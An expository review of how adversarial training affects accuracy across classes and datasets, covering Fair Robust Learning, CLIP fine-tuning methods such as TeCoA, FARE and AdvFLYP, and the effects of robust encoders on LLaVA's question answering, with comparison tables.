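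How unequal the losses look depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as multiples of the original error rate. The error rate more than triples for both cars and cats. If adversarial training tripled every class's error rate, the hard classes would lose the most points without any special effect on them. The figures are fairly close to this pattern, although errors grow about 3.1-fold for the four hardest classes together and 2.3-fold for the other six. Ordinary error also only partly predicts how much a class loses, since horses were only slightly easier than deer and lost less than a third as much.

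Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in photographs. The digits 8 and 3 had the highest ordinary error rates and lost the most accuracy (13.6 and 10.1 points). But the digit 6 lost 9.6 points despite being one of the easier digits.

They describe the differences between classes in ordinary networks as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the error rate for cats is six times that for cars. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) more accurately say that the differences already exist and that adversarial training widens them. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. On ImageNet, they also found a wider spread in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in an ordinary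 one.

The same classes tend to be hard for every architecture, so Benz and colleagues attribute the differences to the data. They suggest that a class is hard when another class looks like it. Their networks misclassified cats as dogs about as often as dogs as cats, and on CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into 20 groups, most mistakes were between classes in the same group. The distance between classes is also central to the theory of the accuracy loss.

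### How a robust boundary favours the easy class

Xu and colleagues used a simple model to ask whether the wider gap is only a side effect of lower average accuracy. In the model, each image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. In the easy class, each number comes from a normal distribution with mean −η and standard deviation σ. In the hard class, the mean is +η and the standard deviation is larger, at Kσ with K greater than 1.

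The best linear classifier adds up the numbers and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold lies nearer the easy class because the hard class is more spread out. An attacker with radius ε can move every number by ε towards the other class. Training against this attacker is the same as ordinary training with the two means moved inwards to −(η − ε) and +(η − ε), which moves the best threshold towards the hard class.

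For example, take a single number per image, means of −3 and 3, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a radius of 1:

| Classifier | Threshold | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.78 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Robust | −0.34 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The average error rises by less than half a point, but the gap between the classes grows from 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the higher average error doesn't fully explain the wider gap in this model.

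In this model the easy class improves, but in CIFAR-10 every class gets worse. Xu and colleagues therefore extended the model with many weak features, whose class means are within the attack radius of zero. These features help classify clean images, but an attacker can reverse them, so a robust classifier ignores them. In the extended model, both classes lose accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

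A class can also be hard because it is rare. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analysed two classes with the same spread. When the classes are equally common, both lose the same accuracy under the robust classifier. When one is rarer, the robust classifier favours the common class more than the standard one does. In one example, where one class is about seven times as common as the other, the rare class's error rate rises from below 0.1% to 50%, while the common class's stays below 0.1%. Rarity can't explain the losses on cats, since CIFAR-10 is balanced, but it could add to the losses on unbalanced real-world data.

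### What it costs to protect the hard classes

If part of the accuracy lost on hard classes comes from where the decision boundary lies, moving the boundary should recover that part. Xu and colleagues tried two ways to move it, which they call Fair Robust Learning. Reweighting gives more weight during training to classes whose error is much higher than average. Remargining trains those classes with a larger perturbation radius. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the smaller network.

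| Training | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Average error under attack | Worst-class error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With reweighting and remargining | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The paper's figures for the worst class vary slightly, which is why the error for cats was 34.8% above. Reweighting lowered the worst class's clean error by 11.3 points and raised the average clean error by only half a point. An ordinary network's worst-class error is 11.3%, so reweighting recovered about half of the accuracy the worst class had lost. On SVHN, it also reduced the average clean error, from 9.4% to 7.9%.

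Benz and colleagues used a simpler scheme, which lowered average accuracy more. After each pass through the training data, it raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the weight of the rest. The worst class went from about 30 points below average to about 10 points below, but average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75% and average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

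Most later methods try to even out robust accuracy across classes, so they provide less evidence about clean-accuracy loss. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) divides several of them into those that weight all classes and those that focus on the class that is currently worst. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes others that adjust the attack for each class or shift robustness between similar classes. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the differences between classes without running attacks or retraining the model.

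### Difficulty or radius?

The radius strongly affects how much accuracy a model loses, as the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues show. But it can't explain why models lose eight times as many points on cats as on ships, because the attacker had the same radius for both. It also doesn't explain why models lost as much accuracy on ImageNet, the harder dataset, as on CIFAR-10, because the radius was smaller on ImageNet.

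Difficulty therefore seems to matter at a given radius, at least when it comes from classes that look alike. The evidence is strongest for classes within one dataset. Datasets differ from each other in the number of classes, the number of examples per class and often the image size, and no experiment here varies these one at a time while training matched ordinary and robust networks. Zero-shot tests of CLIP avoid part of this problem because they use the same ordinary encoder and the same robust encoder on every dataset.

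## What happens when CLIP is adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet?

Adversarial fine-tuning briefly trains a pretrained CLIP encoder on attacked images, usually from ImageNet. Researchers do this because it takes far less compute than training CLIP from scratch with attacks. With the most common method, at an attack radius of 4/255, the encoder stays accurate on everyday objects but loses about half its accuracy on car models and flower species. Training on attacked images seems to cause most of the loss, but the choice of fine-tuning images also has a large effect.

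### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Let φ(x) be the embedding of an image x, meaning the list of numbers that the vision encoder produces for it. Let ψ(t_k) be the text encoder's embedding of a description of class k, such as "A photo of a goldfish". The score of class k is the cosine similarity f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)), which depends on the angle between the two embeddings and not on their lengths. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the loss for an image with correct class y as

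$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}},$$

where K is 1,000 for ImageNet. Training lowers this loss on images that PGD has perturbed, and it changes only the vision encoder. Each perturbed image therefore moves towards the description of its own class and away from the other 999. The loss contains no descriptions of car models or orchids, so nothing stops training from moving their images to the wrong places.

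FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues developed as an alternative, uses neither labels nor text. It compares the new encoder φ with the original one, φ_Org:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \big\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

The attack looks for a perturbed image z whose embedding is as far as possible from the original embedding of the clean image, and training pulls it back. The clean image is itself one of the permitted values of z, so a low loss also means that the clean embedding has hardly moved. This protects every class, because Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any text t

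$$\big| \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t)) \big| \leq \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2} \, \big\| \phi(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \big\|_2 .$$

Suppose an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.1. Its similarity to each class then changes by at most 0.02, so the predicted label can change only if another class was within 0.04 of the top one. Gaps this small are more likely between two model years of the same car than between a car and a dog. Even with FARE, therefore, a change that is harmless for broad classes can cause errors on fine ones. FARE also keeps the embedding's length roughly constant, which matters when the encoder supplies features to a model such as LLaVA.

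In their main experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with both methods for two passes through ImageNet, using ten-step PGD. This took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

### How much accuracy each dataset loses

The table shows clean accuracy for the original CLIP and for encoders fine-tuned at 4/255. The figures for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet come from Wang and colleagues, who tested the same kinds of encoder, and the rest come from Schlarmann and colleagues. All the encoders have the same architecture.

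| Dataset | Contents | CLIP | TeCoA4 | FARE4 | Relative drop, TeCoA4 | Relative drop, FARE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes, used for fine-tuning | 74.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% | 0% | 6% |
| STL-10 | Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 6% | 3% |
| Caltech | Common objects | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 6% | −2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings of ImageNet classes | 59.6% | 54.2% | 56.7% | 9% | 5% |
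| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renderings | 87.9% | 74.3% | 80.2% | 15% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Thumbnails in ten classes | 95.2% | 79.6% | 77.7% | 16% | 18% |
| Oxford Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 18% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Thumbnails in 100 classes | 71.1% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 29% | 21% |
| DTD | Textures | 55.2% | 38.0% | 43.8% | 31% | 21% |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 51% | 18% |
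| Flowers | Flower species | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% | 52% | 27% |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft models | 31.8% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 63% | 31% |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 64% | 71% |
| PCAM | Tissue with or without tumour | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4% | 4% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 68.9% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 43% | 36% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an ordinary network mislabels | 70.8% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 72% | 67% |

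TeCoA does not reduce CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but it reduces accuracy by 40 points on cars and 41 on flowers. It loses 20 points on aircraft, which is a larger share of CLIP's accuracy there than on cars, because the original encoder labelled only 31.8% of aircraft correctly. Accuracy on PCAM hardly falls because the original encoder was barely better than guessing between the dataset's two classes.

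CLIP's original accuracy on a task is a poor guide to how much of it is lost. CLIP is less accurate on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch than on cars (59.6% compared with 77.9%), yet TeCoA loses 9% of that accuracy on drawings and 51% on cars. The loss on drawings may be so small because ImageNet-Sketch has the same classes as ImageNet. Overlap with ImageNet may also explain why pet breeds lose much less than cars or flowers, even though telling breeds apart requires fine distinctions. ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred dog breeds, but only broad kinds of car and aeroplane and very few flowers.

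ImageNet-A also takes its classes from ImageNet, but it has the largest relative drop. Switching from TeCoA to FARE recovers only 4 of the 51 points lost on ImageNet-A, compared with 26 of the 40 lost on fine-grained car classes. Preserving the embeddings of ordinary ImageNet photographs apparently does little to preserve accuracy on photographs with unusual views and settings. Satellite images differ even more from ImageNet photographs, and FARE does worse on them than TeCoA.

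FARE's higher clean accuracy can come partly from lower robustness. Among encoders fine-tuned at 2/255, an attack at 4/255 leaves FARE with an average accuracy of 20.5% on the zero-shot datasets of Schlarmann and colleagues, and TeCoA with 27.0%. But the two encoders in the table have almost the same average accuracy under an attack at 4/255 (32.4% for FARE4 and 31.9% for TeCoA4).

### Fine-tuning without attacks

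*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) provides a control for the effect of fine-tuning on narrow data. Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned one copy of a smaller CLIP on clean Tiny-ImageNet images and other copies on the same dataset with adversarial methods that included TeCoA and FARE, using attacks with a radius of only 1/255. The clean copy is a better control for TeCoA than for FARE, because the original encoder already has zero loss under FARE without attacks, so training would not change it.

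In the table, "lost to fine-tuning" is the drop in accuracy from the original CLIP to the copy fine-tuned on clean images. "Further loss" is the drop from that copy to TeCoA, and the last column gives that second drop as a share of the clean copy's accuracy.

| Dataset | CLIP | Clean fine-tuning | TeCoA | Lost to fine-tuning (points) | Further loss with attacks (points) | Further loss, relative |
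|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96.4% | 94.5% | 87.4% | 1.9 | 7.1 | 8% |
| Caltech-101 | 85.7% | 83.6% | 71.7% | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14% |
| Caltech-256 | 81.7% | 78.5% | 61.1% | 3.2 | 17.4 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 84.9% | 64.6% | 0.2 | 20.3 | 24% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.4% | 84.1% | 62.1% | 3.3 | 22.0 | 26% |
| Flowers | 65.5% | 53.4% | 36.8% | 12.1 | 16.6 | 31% |
| DTD (textures) | 40.6% | 36.5% | 25.2% | 4.2 | 11.3 | 31% |
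| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.5% | 55.7% | 36.7% | 2.8 | 19.0 | 34% |
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 54.2% | 34.9% | 5.5 | 19.4 | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 59.5% | 36.0% | −2.4 | 23.6 | 40% |
| EuroSAT | 42.6% | 27.6% | 16.6% | 15.0 | 11.1 | 40% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0% | 42.1% | 20.9% | 9.9 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 83.9% | 64.9% | 30.0% | 19.0 | 34.9 | 54% |
| Country211 (where a photograph was taken) | 15.3% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 61% |
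| FGVC Aircraft | 20.1% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 6.1 | 8.7 | 62% |
| PCAM | 52.0% | 47.2% | 50.0% | 4.8 | −2.8 | −6% |
| Average of the 16 | 61.5% | 55.8% | 40.3% | 5.7 | 15.6 | 28% |

On average, clean fine-tuning accounts for 27% of TeCoA's total accuracy loss, and the other 73% appears only when fine-tuning includes attacks. The share due to clean fine-tuning varies widely, from about 1% on CIFAR-10 to 32% on cars, around 40% on flowers and aircraft, and 57% on satellite images. Fine-tuning on narrow data therefore exaggerates the difference between everyday objects and specialised subjects.

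The difference remains when the clean copy replaces the original CLIP as the baseline. Attacks still remove 50% of the remaining accuracy on cars and 62% on aircraft, compared with 8% on STL-10 and 14% on Caltech-101. The loss on satellite images is 40%, or 63% after subtracting the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing. The pattern is much weaker in percentage points, since accuracy falls by 21.2 points on cars and 20.3 on CIFAR-10. The control therefore supports a larger relative loss on datasets with finer classes, but not a larger loss in points on every one of them.

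The encoders of Schlarmann and colleagues allow a second check, with full-size ImageNet photographs. TeCoA2 and TeCoA4 have the same training data, loss and number of steps, and differ only in the perturbation radius. Doubling the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | TeCoA2 | TeCoA4 | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96.1% | 93.4% | 2.7 | 3% |
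| Caltech | 80.7% | 78.4% | 2.3 | 3% |
| Oxford Pets | 80.0% | 76.1% | 3.9 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 80.2% | 75.2% | 5.0 | 6% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 14.0% | 11.8% | 2.2 | 16% |
| Stanford Cars | 50.1% | 37.9% | 12.2 | 24% |
| Flowers | 51.8% | 38.4% | 13.4 | 26% |
| ImageNet-A | 32.5% | 19.8% | 12.7 | 39% |

Here the harder datasets lose more on both measures, except for aircraft, where accuracy was already too low to fall by many points. Stronger attacks alone can therefore produce the pattern, although its size may also depend on the fine-tuning images.

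Xing and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the encoders by adding random noise to clean images and measuring how far the embeddings moved relative to their length. Clean fine-tuning reduced this movement somewhat, while adversarial fine-tuning reduced it by orders of magnitude, though less with FARE than with TeCoA. They argue that this insensitivity makes the encoders robust but also less able to capture fine differences between images.

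### Does overfitting explain the loss?

Wang and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the encoder adapts to ImageNet and gets worse at everything else, so they trained ΔCLIP with attacks from the start, on web-scale data. Their results offer some support for this suspicion. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs that other researchers collected in the same way as the first. The original CLIP and TeCoA4 are almost equally accurate on the first set, but on the second, CLIP's accuracy is 5.7 points lower and TeCoA4's is 10.8 points lower.

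An experiment by Schlarmann and colleagues with a smaller encoder supports the same conclusion. When they raised FARE's learning rate tenfold, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.1% to 51.7% and robust accuracy on ImageNet also rose, but average accuracy on the other datasets fell from 48.6% to 44.4%.

Xing and colleagues also blame overfitting for the accuracy loss on other datasets, because their fine-tuned encoders beat the original CLIP on clean Tiny-ImageNet images. The control model, fine-tuned on clean images, makes that argument much weaker. Its Tiny-ImageNet accuracy rose by 19.4 points, from 57.6% to 77.1%, while TeCoA's rose by only 13.2. If adapting to the fine-tuning dataset were the main cause of the loss on other datasets, the control should have lost the most, but it lost 5.7 points on average and TeCoA lost 21.3.

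Overfitting could therefore reasonably explain much of the damage on satellite images and some of it on flowers, but it can't alone explain most of the average drop in accuracy. Narrow data may still make the attacks more harmful. FARE's loss, for example, constrains the embeddings of attacked ImageNet photographs but not those of satellite images. Detecting an effect that needs both attacks and narrow data requires adversarial fine-tuning on different images, because a clean control includes no attacks.

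### Fine-tuning on broader data

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran TeCoA on full ImageNet, again with a small CLIP and a radius of 1/255. It also tested a new method, AdvFLYP, which trains CLIP to match images with captions, as in its original training, but uses attacked versions of a million captioned images from the web. The next table compares these results with the earlier ones for Tiny-ImageNet. The original CLIP scores nearly the same in both papers, except on EuroSAT, where the scores differ by four points.

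| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet | TeCoA on ImageNet | AdvFLYP on web data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96.4% | 87.4% | 91.5% | 90.7% |
| Caltech-101 | 86.2% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Flowers | 65.6% | 36.8% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| Food-101 | 83.8% | 30.0% | 55.8% | 64.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.1% | 20.9% | 34.1% | 45.0% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 20.2% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 16.1% |
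| EuroSAT | 38.3% | 16.6% | 27.0% | 23.8% |
| Average of 14 datasets | 62.0% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 54.3% |

Moving TeCoA from Tiny-ImageNet to ImageNet roughly halves the average accuracy loss, from 22 points to 11. This 11-point reduction is larger than the 5.7 points lost to clean fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, so the choice of training images seems to matter more when fine-tuning is adversarial. ImageNet has five times as many classes, over ten times as many images, and much sharper photographs. The learning rates and stopping rules also differed, so the data may not explain the whole improvement.

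Web data helps most on classes that ImageNet covers poorly. The relative drop in accuracy falls from 35% to 14% on cars and from 33% to 20% on aircraft. On pets, which ImageNet covers well, it rises from 6% to 9%. AdvFLYP also changes the loss function, but *Finetune Like You Pretrain* gives some evidence that the data matters. Training on ImageNet images with generated captions improved robustness over existing methods by less than training on the web pairs did. Even with web data, accuracy drops more on these fine-grained classes than on the common objects in Caltech-101, where the drop is only 3%.

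Adding a penalty for moving the embeddings, an idea similar to FARE's, raised AdvFLYP's average clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% without lowering its robust accuracy. FARE, fine-tuned on ImageNet, had higher clean accuracy in the same tests (59.5%), but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 21.0%, compared with 35.0% for AdvFLYP with the penalty. TGA-ZSR, also tested, had a clean accuracy of 53.3% and a robust accuracy of 37.9% under PGD, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

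Other recent work still uses FARE as the standard to beat on clean accuracy:

- *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports 47.3% on cars for FARE and 34.2% for TeCoA, but 94.3% and 92.3% on STL-10. FARE's advantage is again much larger on the finer classes.
- *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports higher clean accuracy than FARE on ImageNet and all 14 other datasets, by 2.5% on average, while still fine-tuning on ImageNet. Better methods can evidently recover some of the loss without broader data.
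- *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, for every method it compares. Its own method has slightly lower clean accuracy than FARE, but loses much less than methods that train on class labels.

These methods have done little to preserve CLIP's accuracy on unusual views of familiar objects. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, the original small CLIP scores 29.7% on ImageNet-A. PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that keeps the encoder's predictions close to those of the original CLIP, scores 12.3% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The full version of AdvFLYP scores 13.3% after fine-tuning on web data. This is a relative drop of 55%, compared with 33% on ObjectNet and 12% on ImageNet.

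This is some of the best evidence that accuracy falls more on harder pictures, because the web pairs are not biased towards ImageNet. But the pairs come from LAION-400M, the collection used to train OpenCLIP, which scores 24 points below OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet-A even without adversarial training. Fine-tuning on even a million LAION pairs might therefore give CLIP some of OpenCLIP's weaknesses. Researchers could measure this effect by fine-tuning another copy of CLIP on the same pairs without attacks.

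## Do robust encoders make models worse at answering questions about images?

Replacing LLaVA's vision encoder with a robust one lowers its accuracy on almost every kind of question, but by very different amounts. With the robust encoder FARE4, LLaVA loses about a quarter of its accuracy at reading text in photographs, 8% on general questions about everyday scenes, and 3% on school science. Accuracy therefore falls most on tasks that depend on small visual details and less on tasks that depend on knowledge or inference, although some of the latter are easy to answer without looking at the picture.

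### Swapping the encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues put their robust encoders into the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, and changed nothing else. Besides answering questions, the model wrote captions for COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photos with five human captions per photo. The captions were scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the human ones and weights distinctive words more than common ones. CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100.

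| Benchmark | CLIP | FARE4 | TeCoA4 | Relative drop, FARE4 | Relative drop, TeCoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA with images | 64.5 | 62.3 | 59.9 | 3% | 7% |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 8% | 15% |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 10% | 15% |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 88.3 | 11% | 24% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 21% | 37% |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 27.6 | 20.7 | 26% | 44% |

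TextVQA has the largest drop of the question sets, both in points and in relative terms, so its low starting score is not the only reason it stands out. Resolution probably doesn't explain this either, because both robust encoders were fine-tuned at 224 pixels and CLIP's 37.1% almost exactly matches what Wang and colleagues found for CLIP at that size.

Narrow fine-tuning data could have caused some of the loss, but as with the classification datasets, comparing the two training radii helps to isolate the effect of the attacks. Training against stronger attacks is enough on its own to lower accuracy more on TextVQA, which requires reading, than on the other tasks. FARE4's accuracy is 13% lower than FARE2's on TextVQA (27.6% compared with 31.9%), 5% lower on VQAv2 and 2% lower on ScienceQA. For TeCoA, the same change in radius lowers accuracy by 14%, 6% and 2%.

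A larger language model doesn't make up for what the encoder has lost. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, CLIP, FARE4 and TeCoA4 score 39.1%, 29.0% and 22.0% on TextVQA. Each score is slightly higher than with the smaller model, but the drops relative to CLIP are the same, at 26% for FARE4 and 44% for TeCoA4. The drops on VQAv2 also hardly change. OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model and connects it to CLIP in a different way, loses less accuracy with FARE4 and TeCoA4, but the relative drops are still larger on TextVQA (22% and 35%) than on VQAv2 (5% and 8%).

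Part of the loss may arise because LLaVA's connecting network was trained on the original CLIP's features and can work less well with a new encoder that arranges the same information differently. Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far each method moved the embeddings of 500 clean ImageNet images. The average squared distance from the original was 47.6 for FARE4 and 292.7 for TeCoA4. TeCoA's larger losses could therefore come partly from this mismatch, which retraining the connecting network might fix.

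FARE has a subtler version of this problem. Its loss compares only the encoder's summary of the whole image, while LLaVA uses the features of individual patches. In principle, the features of a patch containing a street name could change a lot while the summary stays the same. But Schlarmann and colleagues report that including the patches in the loss did not help in early experiments, so this probably isn't the main reason for the poor text reading.

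Their sample captions of unaltered photographs illustrate what goes wrong. For a photograph of a person in gloves holding a vial of liquid, LLaVA mentions a blue object in the person's hand when it uses TeCoA4, and a box when it uses FARE4. For a hospital bed with a monitor, LLaVA with TeCoA4 describes a television in front of a blue chair. These captions get the general arrangement roughly right but misidentify the objects. They are only examples, and in other samples the FARE4 captions are as good as those from the original encoder.

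### Missed objects

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. Researchers usually treat it as a test of hallucination, in which a model reports objects that aren't there, but its F1 score also falls when a model misses objects that are present. In one example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA with TeCoA4 answers that there are no people in a photograph where many are clearly visible.

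The benchmark has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version uses any object, the popular version uses common ones, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a knife when the picture shows a fork. Robust encoders lose a similar amount on all three. On the random, popular and adversarial versions, FARE4 loses 8.1, 8.1 and 8.6 F1 points, and TeCoA4 loses 12.6, 12.1 and 12.4. If a robust encoder mainly made the language model fall back on what is likely, the losses should be clearly largest on the adversarial version. Missing objects that are present would explain such even losses better than reporting objects that are absent, though F1 scores alone can't settle it.

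Robust encoders make LLaVA noticeably worse at recognising that an object is present, which requires no chain of inference. The drop looks modest as a share of the full POPE score, but a model can score 66.7 without using the image, by always answering "yes". LLaVA loses 46% of its advantage over that baseline with FARE4 and 69% with TeCoA4. Measured against random guessing, which scores about 50, the losses are 24% and 36%.

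### GQA, MME and VizWiz

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA on a wider set of benchmarks. Their CLIP encoder took 336-pixel images. They don't give the resolution of the robust encoders in this comparison, but these are probably the 224-pixel encoders they used in a separate comparison, because the robust models' scores on TextVQA and VQAv2 differ by less than 1.5 points between the two.

The table includes VQAv2 and TextVQA as reference points. The adjusted drops for VQAv2 and GQA use the scores of the older question-only networks as baselines. For MME, the baseline is the random-guessing score of 750 out of 2,000.

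| Benchmark | CLIP, 336 pixels | FARE4 | TeCoA4 | Relative drop, FARE4 / TeCoA4 | Adjusted drop, FARE4 / TeCoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 54.1 | 55.4 | 55.7 | −2% / −3% | – |
| GQA | 62.0 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 10% / 14% | 30% / 42% |
| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 11% / 18% | 26% / 41% |
| MME (perception part) | 1,511 | 1,293 | 1,187 | 14% / 21% | 29% / 43% |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 27.1 | 20.4 | 41% / 56% | – |

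The mismatch in resolution inflates these losses. In the separate comparison, where CLIP also runs at 224 pixels, FARE4 loses 5.1 points on VQAv2 instead of 8.8, and 10.8 on TextVQA instead of 19.0. The losses on GQA and MME are probably inflated too, by an unknown amount.

Multi-step questions show no clear extra loss in this comparison. GQA's questions often take several steps, such as finding the table, then the object on it, then that object's colour. Most VQAv2 questions take one step, and MME asks only yes-or-no questions. After the baselines are subtracted, scores on all three fall by almost the same share of what the image contributed.

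VizWiz is the exception: both robust encoders score slightly higher than CLIP. Many of its photographs are blurred or badly framed, so they may contain little fine detail for a robust encoder to lose. A weaker encoder might also lead LLaVA to answer "unanswerable" more often, which is sometimes correct. The results don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, the higher scores wouldn't mean that the robust encoders encode images better.

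### An ordinary robust classifier inside LLaVA

Unlike the TeCoA and FARE encoders, most adversarially trained vision models have no CLIP pretraining. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested one such model, a ViT-B/16 image classifier adversarially trained from scratch on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. They compared the same encoder on questions about text, scenes and outside knowledge, so their study is the closest available test of whether an ordinary robust model loses more accuracy on harder tasks.

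A LLaVA built for CLIP can't use the classifier's features, so Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with the classifier as its image encoder, following the standard two stages. In the first stage, they trained the connecting network on captioned images to turn the features into inputs for the language model, a version of Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. In the second, they trained the connecting network and the language model together on questions and answers about images. Neither stage included attacks.

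Malik and colleagues also tested CLIP, FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, keeps the new features close to the original ones. To avoid the mismatch in resolution, they fine-tuned new copies of FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4 at 336 pixels to match their CLIP. They list all these models under standard LLaVA training but elsewhere describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as needing no retraining, so it is unclear whether LLaVA was trained with those two encoders.

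| Benchmark | CLIP | FARE4 | Sim-CLIP4 | Robust ViT-B/16 | Relative drop, FARE4 | Relative drop, Sim-CLIP4 | Relative drop, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 52.40 | 53.04 | 44.96 | 7% | 6% | 20% |
| VizWiz | 43.55 | 43.65 | 42.49 | 33.74 | 0% | 2% | 23% |
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 67.10 | 65.08 | 57.90 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.30 | 108.69 | 106.80 | 77.31 | 10% | 12% | 36% |
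| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 79.37 | 66.42 | 64.45 | 31.34 | 16% | 19% | 61% |
| TextVQA | 42.86 | 31.00 | 24.86 | 9.80 | 28% | 42% | 77% |

With the robust classifier, LLaVA loses more than three-quarters of its accuracy on TextVQA, which tests the ability to read text in images. It loses about a fifth on questions that require outside knowledge and slightly more than that on general questions. The losses with FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4 are smaller but follow much the same order.

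Each score comes from only 500 images, so the sampling error is about two points for a score near 50%. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), also indicates the uncertainty. It reported 44.1% for CLIP and 33.4% for FARE4 on TextVQA, and 59.0% and 54.2% on OK-VQA. Its score for CLIP on VizWiz was 38.8%, almost five points lower than in the newer study. Differences of a few points are therefore unreliable, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap between a 33-point loss on TextVQA and an 11-point loss on OK-VQA.

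How much of those 33 points adversarial training caused is much less certain. The robust ViT-B/16 differs from CLIP in at least three other ways:

- It is smaller, with less than a third as many parameters.
- It probably sees less of each image. CLIP divides a 336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A ViT-B/16 with the usual 224-pixel input has only 196 patches of 16 by 16. The same cut in resolution cost CLIP itself about nine points on TextVQA.
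- It learned from ImageNet's class labels and never from captions. A caption on the web often repeats the words on a sign or a book cover, which gives CLIP a reason to learn to read. Almost nothing in ImageNet's labels rewards reading.

A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet in the same way but without attacks would control for all three differences. Malik and colleagues did not include one in this comparison, so 77% is an upper estimate of the effect of adversarial training on reading, and possibly far too high. FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4, which have CLIP's size, resolution and original training, lose 12 and 18 points. The remaining 15 to 21 points could come from the three differences, from the much longer adversarial training, or from both.

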